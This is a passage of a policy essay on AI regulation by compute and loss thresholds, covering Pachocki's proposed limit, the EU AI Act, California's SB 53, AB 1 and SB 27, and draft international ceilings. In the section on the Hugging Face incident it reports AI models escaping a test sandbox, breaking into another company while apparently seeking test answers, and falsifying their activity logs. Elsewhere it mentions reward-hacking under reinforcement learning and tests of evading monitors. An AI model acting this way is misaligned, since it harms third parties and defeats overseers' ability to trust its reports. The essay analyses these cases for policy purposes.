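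Kaplan's second concern is that a limit would change how developers train. If they cannot lower their loss further, they have a reason to pretrain smaller models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. That shift could make models less safe for a given level of capability, because a model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to cheat or conceal what it is doing if that earns the reward. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

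Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under the limit. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Progress without improvement in loss was therefore 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit lasting a year would delay capabilities by about six months.

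The limit would slow progress less if developers moved staff and chips from pretraining to later training. To cancel the slowdown completely, they would have to almost double the gain from later training, from 6.9 points to 13.3. But if a point gained through later training is twice as dangerous as one gained through pretraining, an increase of only 46 percent would cancel the safety benefit, and a larger increase would leave people less safe than with no limit. Ivanov is unsure whether his result would hold for the leading companies, especially once a limit had left later training as their only way to improve.

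The third drawback is that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues call the stock of unused methods an overhang. If better methods would otherwise have kept loss falling at the 2026 rate, a year under the limit would store up more than seven years of progress at the old rate. A company could use all of these methods as soon as the limit ended, and anyone who stole them could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because a delay does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time prevents. They would also prefer to restrict research into pretraining methods.

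Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. A score taken after reinforcement learning would fix the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal, but developers would learn it only after training the model. The estimate of research speed is very imprecise, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. The monitoring tests seem the most useful addition, since they address the same weakness as Pachocki's milestone.

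### Different tokens and deliberate errors

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their models' losses hard to compare. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 12 for each. If one company splits the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 16, the first reports a loss of 1.0 and the second a loss of 0.75. A limit of 0.8 would forbid the second model and allow the first.

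Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. OpenAI researchers replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this is not hard. They appear to be right about the adjustment, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference caused by tokenization, and Ivanov's study already used a measure that does not depend on how text is split into tokens. The companies would also need to test on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide.

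Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, since it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could raise loss less obviously by making the model divide the probability of one correct token in every hundred by about 22,000. That would add 10 to the loss on those tokens and 0.1 to the average, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.68 look like one with a loss of 0.78. Raising loss this way may sacrifice almost no capability, unlike cutting training compute.

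Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little more to see whether its loss suddenly drops. Some cases would be ambiguous. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if that raises its next-token loss.

### Whether expected surprises are enough

Pachocki argues for the limit because he expects surprises, and he does not claim that a loss of 0.70 causes any particular harm. There is some evidence for his expectation. Lorica notes that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. But if nobody can predict this, there is little reason to think that danger begins at 0.70 rather than 0.75, or that the next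 surprise will be harmful.

The argument from monitoring is stronger because it does not depend on guessing the capability. If better-pretrained models are harder to monitor, then crossing the limit before better monitors exist is riskier, whatever the models turn out to be able to do. Let r₁ be the chance of a catastrophe if developers cross the limit with today's monitors, r₂ the chance if they wait for better ones, and m the chance that the limit holds until those monitors are ready. Ignoring any benefit from a shorter delay, the limit makes a safe outcome more likely when

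m × (r₁ − r₂) > δ,

where δ is the risk added by heavier reinforcement learning and unused methods. If r₁ is 1 percent, r₂ is 0.4 percent and m is one half, the limit reduces the total risk as long as δ is below 0.3 percentage points.

These numbers are invented, and there are reasons to doubt that m is high. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, and that this is unlikely to change soon. Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company has crossed the limit or whether the industry has reached the milestone. Companies losing money while they wait would have an incentive to accept a weak milestone. A limit with a precise milestone and an independent judge could pass the test, but the version Pachocki published is too vague for anyone to estimate m.

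His call for shared evaluations is much easier to justify. If developers used a loss of 0.70 to decide which models need closer testing, an error would create some unnecessary work for them, and they would have little reason to change how they train. Testers would still have to look beyond a fixed list of known dangers for capabilities that nobody has named.

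## Thresholds that trigger scrutiny

Europe and California treat models differently once a filter has selected them. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier is a useful example because it takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

### A model in the EU

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission may learn about a model before it is trained.

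The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. It must give substantiated arguments that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a developer can argue that its model is well behind the leaders without proving it harmless. Benchmark scores are relevant to that argument, whereas ruling out rare dangerous answers could take the tens of thousands of trials without a dangerous answer that Kaur calculated. Before training, though, the developer has only forecasts, so a convincing rebuttal will usually have to wait until it can test the finished model.

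If the developer does not contest the classification, or the Commission rejects its arguments, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects these duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

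Officials can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its size, its benchmark results and how many businesses and individuals use it. The EU can therefore correct both kinds of error if it has enough staff. Under one projection mentioned earlier, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the developers of a third of them contested the classification, and each case took an official two months, the cases would take one person about nine years.

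### The same model in California

The model triggers no duties in California. Its developer would have to use another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to exceed the threshold, though operations used for later modifications such as fine-tuning would count toward it, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Suppose the same company then trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and had revenue of $2 billion the year before. It does not have to notify the state that it has crossed the threshold, but it must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk and, when it releases the model, a transparency report. According to a California Legislature analysis, that report describes the company's risk assessments, including whether outsiders took part and whether the model reached any of the company's own risk thresholds.

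The law does not prescribe a particular test. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

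Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The maximum EU fine for a company with $2 billion in revenue would be about $60 million. California has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal process, but it also requires much less of developers.

California relies on developers to determine whether SB 53 covers them, and others can't easily check. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing in August 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

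### Why a cheap duty tolerates a rough proxy

A threshold can cover more harmless models for each dangerous one and still break even when the duty it triggers costs less or prevents more harm. The table uses the three invented duties from the break-even analysis and an assumed expected loss of $1 billion from each dangerous model if no duty applies.

| Duty | Cost per model | Share of the loss averted | Harmless models it can cover per dangerous one |
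|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | $50,000 | 5% | 999 |
| Assessment | $1 million | 50% | 499 |
| Ban | $100 million | 100% | 9 |

A report averts $50 million of the loss from the dangerous model, which equals the cost of 1,000 reports, so reporting breaks even with 999 harmless models for each dangerous one. A ban averts 20 times as much but costs 2,000 times as much, so it needs a far more accurate threshold. If the expected loss is only $20 million, reporting breaks even with 19 harmless models for each dangerous one and assessment with nine, while a ban isn't worthwhile even for a model known to be dangerous.

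A low-cost requirement must also avert enough loss to justify covering many harmless models. If the report averted 1 percent of the loss instead of 5, it could cover only 199 harmless models, fewer than the assessment can, although the assessment costs 20 times as much.

A filter also tolerates some errors because later stages can correct them. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written for the AI newsletter Transformer soon after Governor Newsom's 2024 veto, recommended testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and restricting only those found to be dangerous. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then face some testing but no restrictions. Nobody would test a dangerous model below the threshold, so that error would go uncorrected. This is a reason to set the threshold lower for a filter than for a ceiling.

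The argument weakens as the duties become more demanding. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that similar measures had caused OpenAI "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, although Kimura thought they might be needed anyway. Such a rule needs either a threshold that covers fewer harmless models than a disclosure rule does, or an exemption for small companies.

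### The Hugging Face incident

The event that prompted OpenAI's request was also the first serious test of California's filter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

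OpenAI had no duty to report this to California. A state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He seems to have meant a severity threshold, not the compute threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

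The first reason is stronger than the second. The statute's exclusion applies to only one type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the AI agents falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI arguably should have reported this, though state officials evidently disagree. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

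Sam McCandlish of Anthropic offers a different explanation for why the incident went unreported. He says that California's review of its AI law, published in November 2026, attributes it to the compute threshold. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), does not show which explanation is right. It lists recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and give the state power to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Expanding incident reporting fits KQED's explanation. Standards for all AI companies would make the compute threshold less important, but that does not mean the threshold is why this incident went unreported.

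California requires a report only if the model is above the compute threshold and the event fits the definition of an incident. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, so both explanations could be correct.

| | Current definition of an incident | Definition that includes serious break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| The models exceeded 10^26 operations | No report | Report |
| The models did not exceed 10^26 operations | No report | No report |

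Lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable, because the current definition excludes it regardless of the models' compute. Widening the definition would have been enough if the models exceeded the threshold; otherwise, the legislature would have had to change both. KQED's explanation is therefore sufficient whatever the models' compute was, and McCandlish's can at most add a second reason the incident was not reportable.

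State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 but defined a safety incident more broadly, to include some cases of a model acting without a user's request. If Wiener is right, the incident fell outside SB 53 because of that bill's narrower definition. A September 2025 California Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed SB 53's definition to actual harm while considering the bill.

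A wider definition would also produce much better evidence. Suppose that 40 models a year escape their test environments and one escape in 200 injures someone. If developers report only injuries, the state receives about one report every five years, and it could take decades to notice that escapes had become twice as common. It would see the number rise from 40 to 80 within a year if developers reported every escape. The state now relies on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but their investigation covered only 18 days, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

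More reports also mean more work for the officials who read them. Ziosi and her colleagues write that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Without a way to sort the reports, officials might overlook a serious escape among dozens of trivial ones.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm, including serious harm to property. But its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. It is less clear how this request applies to a model not yet released in Europe.

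### 10^25 or 10^26

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected to the whole idea of a compute threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and asked whether regulators should instead evaluate a system's actual risks, whatever it cost to train. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the same compute threshold. It mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

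Transformer responded to the veto by arguing that somebody has to decide which models to evaluate. If the law had no threshold and required every developer to test for dangerous capabilities, start-ups would have to pay for thousands of tests on models that obviously lacked those capabilities.

In October 2026, debate turned to how high the compute threshold should be. Anthropic proposed federal rules that would cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the company's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

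Sacks objected to where the threshold was, not to having one, so Transformer's reply does not answer him. He is probably right about the long-term effect of a threshold based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could already afford. If that price fell by 30 percent a year, it would be about $2.4 million by 2027. But his objection does not apply to a rule that also exempts companies below a certain size, unless they outgrow the exemption.

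Lowering the threshold in May 2026 would have cost only about $15 million, assuming $1 million to assess each of the fifteen or so models that CSIS counted between the two figures. If assessing a dangerous model averts half of a $1 billion expected loss, the extra coverage is worthwhile if there is at least a 3 percent chance that one of the fifteen is dangerous. McCandlish's disclosure that some models below 10^26 FLOP have advanced the frontier makes a chance above 3 percent easy to believe. The projection cited above implies 84 models in that range by the end of 2028, which would raise the required chance to about 17 percent.

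On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in the California legislature. The bill would revise SB 53, lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that AB 1 and a second bill carry out the recommendations of the state's November review and in some places go further. He supports AB 1 and says its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies.

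AB 1 would make the duties heavier and lower the threshold. An embedded evaluator costs much more than a published report, so covering harmless models by mistake would become both more expensive and more common. That combination can still be worthwhile if evaluators prevent much more harm than reports do, or if a company-size test excludes smaller developers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that outside scrutiny increase with risk, with mandatory government testing before release only at the "true frontier". A legislature could follow that principle by requiring a short report starting at 10^25 FLOP and reserving embedded evaluators for a smaller group.

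### Revenue, spending, tests, users and designation

Legislators have tried or considered several other ways to select that group. Each has a characteristic error.

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient or distilled models |
| Company revenue | After a year of sales | Rich companies with nothing to sell yet |
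| Research spending | After a year of spending | Cheap copies of expensive models |
| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that the tests fail to elicit |
| Number of users | After release | Models that companies use internally |
| Official designation | When officials notice a model | Models that officials know little about |

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument against relying on the number of users. At least one of the models was not yet public, so it had no outside users, but it was already capable enough to damage another company. The number of users is more relevant to harms that grow with use, such as manipulation, which is one reason it makes sense for the EU to include it in its criteria for designation.

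Legislators added SB 53's revenue test to spare smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis. But a company can raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. California would require only a basic transparency report from that company, however dangerous its model was.

A threshold based on research spending would catch that company, as well as one that stays at the frontier through many experiments and moderately sized training runs, which Kaplan thinks is possible. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The spending figure includes computing and staff pay. Accountants would have to decide which chips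 and employees count toward frontier research, and a company close to $1 billion would have a reason to describe some of its research as product development.

Capability tests are the most direct trigger, but someone must decide which models to test. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that an unreleased model called Astra had reached its own critical threshold for cyberattack capability. The company paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security controls. A developer without OpenAI's testing staff might have built a model with the same capability and not known.

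*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) judged it undesirable to base thresholds only on general properties of the developer. It considered compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost, but thought it worked best when combined with other measures. It described thresholds based on test results and observed effects as promising, but noted practical problems with both. LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed that, at least for now, combining compute with other measures was better than using a threshold based only on the developer.

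A law that joins two tests with "and" covers fewer models than either test would alone, so it spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Joining them with "or" does the reverse. In an invented example, 60 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and eight of them are dangerous. A law that also requires the developer to be a big spender would cover 25 of the 60, including seven of the dangerous ones. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 instead would cover 20 models, five of them dangerous.

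| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| Above 10^26 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Above 10^25 and a big spender | 25 | 7 | 28% |

With these figures, the combined rule covers two more dangerous models than the higher compute threshold and only three more harmless ones. The remaining dangerous model comes from a smaller developer, and covering it would mean covering 34 harmless models as well. That might be acceptable if coverage required only a short report, but not if it required an embedded evaluator.

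A combined rule works this well only if large spenders develop most of the dangerous models. Distillation could change that, because it lets a small company copy much of what a large one paid to develop. Official designation is a useful supplement because it lets a regulator add a particular model without lowering the threshold for everyone. Officials would first need a reason to look at the small company, such as an incident report or a warning from an outside researcher.

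### Revising the threshold

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, and regulators may have reason to raise or lower it. Transformer proposed raising it slowly as testing showed that models of a given size were safe, so that only the leading companies had to comply. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering the same dangerous capabilities. Transformer limited its proposal to detecting new capabilities when they first emerge, and left open how to deal with them after they spread to smaller models.

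A regulator could set a low threshold for capabilities already known to be dangerous and a higher one for capabilities nobody has seen yet. Developers of smaller models would then test only for the known dangers, which is cheaper than a full investigation.

The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can also add benchmarks and indicators. The European Parliament and member state governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. By late July 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold, despite the calls for an update that Bertuzzi reported.

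California considered other arrangements but left revision to legislators. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the vetoed bill would have let a state agency set the threshold by regulation from 2027, with the original definition staying in force until it did. The bill also used training cost as a second test and adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope, but legislators replaced this with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 before the first advice was due.

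Revising a threshold through legislation can be slow. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless the legislature adds an urgency clause by a two-thirds vote or uses another special procedure. If AB 1 passed in 2027 and took effect in January 2028, that would be almost 13 months after its introduction. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a developer with 10^25 FLOP could by then match a model that would have needed about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. If the reduction is tenfold each year, the figure is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new threshold would correspond to roughly the same capability as the old one does today.

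LawAI therefore recommends designing definitions so that officials can update them quickly, regularly and easily. The legislature could also write a formula into the law that, for example, divides the threshold by three every year. This would save time but commit the state to an estimate of algorithmic progress that could easily be wrong. If the real factor were 1.5, then after three years the threshold would be eight times too low for the capability it was meant to track, and the law would cover many weaker models.

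Giving officials discretion avoids that problem but makes the threshold less predictable, and companies would lobby the officials instead of the legislators. Some notice would make changes easier to plan for. The new threshold could apply only to training runs planned after the change, so that a developer that had already reserved chips for a run could follow the old rule. A reporting duty may not need this exception, because a company that learns halfway through training that it must write a report has lost very little.

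Congress could interrupt this process. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations of California's review.

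## Thresholds that set a ceiling

A ceiling on training compute is useful only if developers who obey it build less dangerous models than they otherwise would have. A threshold used as a filter does not depend on this causal claim. More is also at stake with a ceiling. The 400-billion-parameter model that triggers no duties in California would be illegal under the most detailed draft treaty, because its training used 36 times the permitted compute.

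### The draft superintelligence agreement

That draft comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

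Nobody in a member country could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. That would still allow, for example, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Many of these have openly released weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can try to prevent large modifications. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

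To enforce this, governments would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days.

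The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a compute limit would fail otherwise. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

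Such measures have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and in 1975 biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, these precedents show that such measures are feasible but not that they would work for AI.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues also thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption became less plausible a year later, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If AI agents can do the experiments, interviewing human experts is less useful, so inspectors would also have to monitor what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues consider that much harder than detecting a new training run.

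### Why 10^24

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it is "below the level at which we expect AIs to be dangerous" with 2025 methods and leaves a buffer for further progress. They do not claim that anyone knows the level at which AIs become dangerous, and they ask readers to treat the draft's numbers as guesses. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

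Existing models provide little evidence about where to set a ceiling. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. If each of 100 models had independently had a 3 percent chance of causing one, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 5 percent. The record is therefore evidence against large risks from models of that kind, but it provides little evidence about the risks of superintelligence, because none of those models was superintelligent.

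The ceiling also leaves little buffer. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it under the ceiling by August 2026. The head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

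Restricting a harmless model by mistake would have serious consequences for its developer. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which applies Bentham's idea of a presumed offence internationally. Members could respond with sanctions and eventually disrupt the project. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a harmless translation model would face the same presumption unless it had obtained an exception.

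Scher and colleagues defend a low ceiling on the grounds that setting it too high may lead to everyone's death, while setting it too low would only deprive people of some useful models. That argument would equally support a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. The practical lower limit comes from enforcement. They chose 16 chips as the largest unmonitored cluster partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

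### A thousandfold disagreement

Others who want a ceiling would set it much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and don't specify a ceiling. The other four are listed below with their lead authors.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Permission needed above | Fastest cluster allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
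| Scher, *An International Agreement* | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No fixed limit |
| Al Ramiah, *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | No fixed limit |
| Miotti, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 cost estimate, the chips for the largest legal training run would cost about $700,000 under the lowest ceiling and $700 million under the highest. Dozens of models that existed when Scher and colleagues wrote exceeded the lowest ceiling. The highest would have forbidden at most three of the models that CSIS counted in May 2026. For comparison, the American and international limits on workers' radiation doses differ by a factor of 2.5.

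Some of the disagreement is about aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop general progress, while a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow licensed models larger than nearly all of today's. A proposal's other rules matter too. At Miotti's maximum speed, a run would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would stop most developers before they reached the ceiling. All four proposals would require permission to train a model above 10^25 FLOP.

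Even so, a thousandfold spread would be hard to sustain if anyone had good evidence of where the danger begins. Suppose a regulator thinks the smallest dangerous training run uses between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and is equally likely to fall in any of the three tenfold ranges within that span. A ceiling of 10^25 then has a one in three chance of being too high. If training efficiency triples every year, the whole span moves down by about a factor of ten in two years, and the chance rises to two in three. The ceiling could still make a safe outcome more likely in the meantime, but the regulator would have no basis for calling 10^25 the safe level.

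### What inspectors can see

One argument for a compute ceiling is that governments can check compliance. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and their production depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory.

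Finding chips that people already own is harder. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is easy to spot. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

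The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to exceed three of the proposed ceilings, at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100 chips | To pass 10^24 | To pass 10^25 | To pass 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

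A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest ceiling in less than two weeks, but could not realistically exceed the highest. A lower ceiling therefore gives a wider safety margin but is harder to enforce. Arms control negotiators faced the same choice with the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests.

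Financial records and informants can help where satellites fail. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain untraced. They say nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if owners deliberately conceal their facilities. This evidence supports a ceiling that only very large clusters can break, but gives much less support to one at 10^24.

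A ceiling would reduce the number of developers training enormous models, but it might not leave fewer developers to watch, as advocates hope. If $700,000 worth of chips is enough to train the most powerful legal model, far more companies can afford to compete at the limit, and any of them could use a new method that made models of that size dangerous.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit the speed of large companies' AI research, not the size of the models they train. Lifland and colleagues describe two main limits, both starting on 1 April 2027. Developers above the bill's $1 billion spending threshold could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate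 that research. During the wait, they could still sell the model and use it for safety and security work. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, thinks it could lead to absolute limits on capability. He says he would not have endorsed anything like it a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly. A separate bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

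*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) points out that a compute cap takes effect immediately, while a deployment lag matters more later. An example company in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. Capping that share at 15 percent would leave the research with less than a quarter of its former compute. But because the cap is a percentage, the amount of research compute it allows grows with the company's total. If the total doubled every year, the research would have as much compute as before in about two years.

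A wait slows research more when AI research tools are improving faster. If the tools' productivity doubled every year, a company that had to use three-month-old tools would be about 16 percent less productive. If it doubled every two months, the company would be about 65 percent less productive.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough on its own. Lifland and colleagues say it is quite optimistic to expect SB 27 to gain about a year. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it, so they have no obvious reason to understate its effect. Both estimates come from models of a process that nobody has observed.

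Enforcement is a weak point. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and the bill does not require independent checks of the reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The wait is one of these limits, even though it does not mention compute. Only the attorney general, who recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, could enforce the bill.

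### Work that moves below the line

Lifland and colleagues worry most that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could train a smaller model and use it for research the day it was finished. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for such a model to outperform the older, larger one the company would otherwise have to use.

Whether they are right depends on how large the older model is. Let C be its training compute, t the length of the wait in years, and g the annual gain in efficiency. A new model at 10^25 FLOP is better than the old one if

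g^t > C / 10^25.

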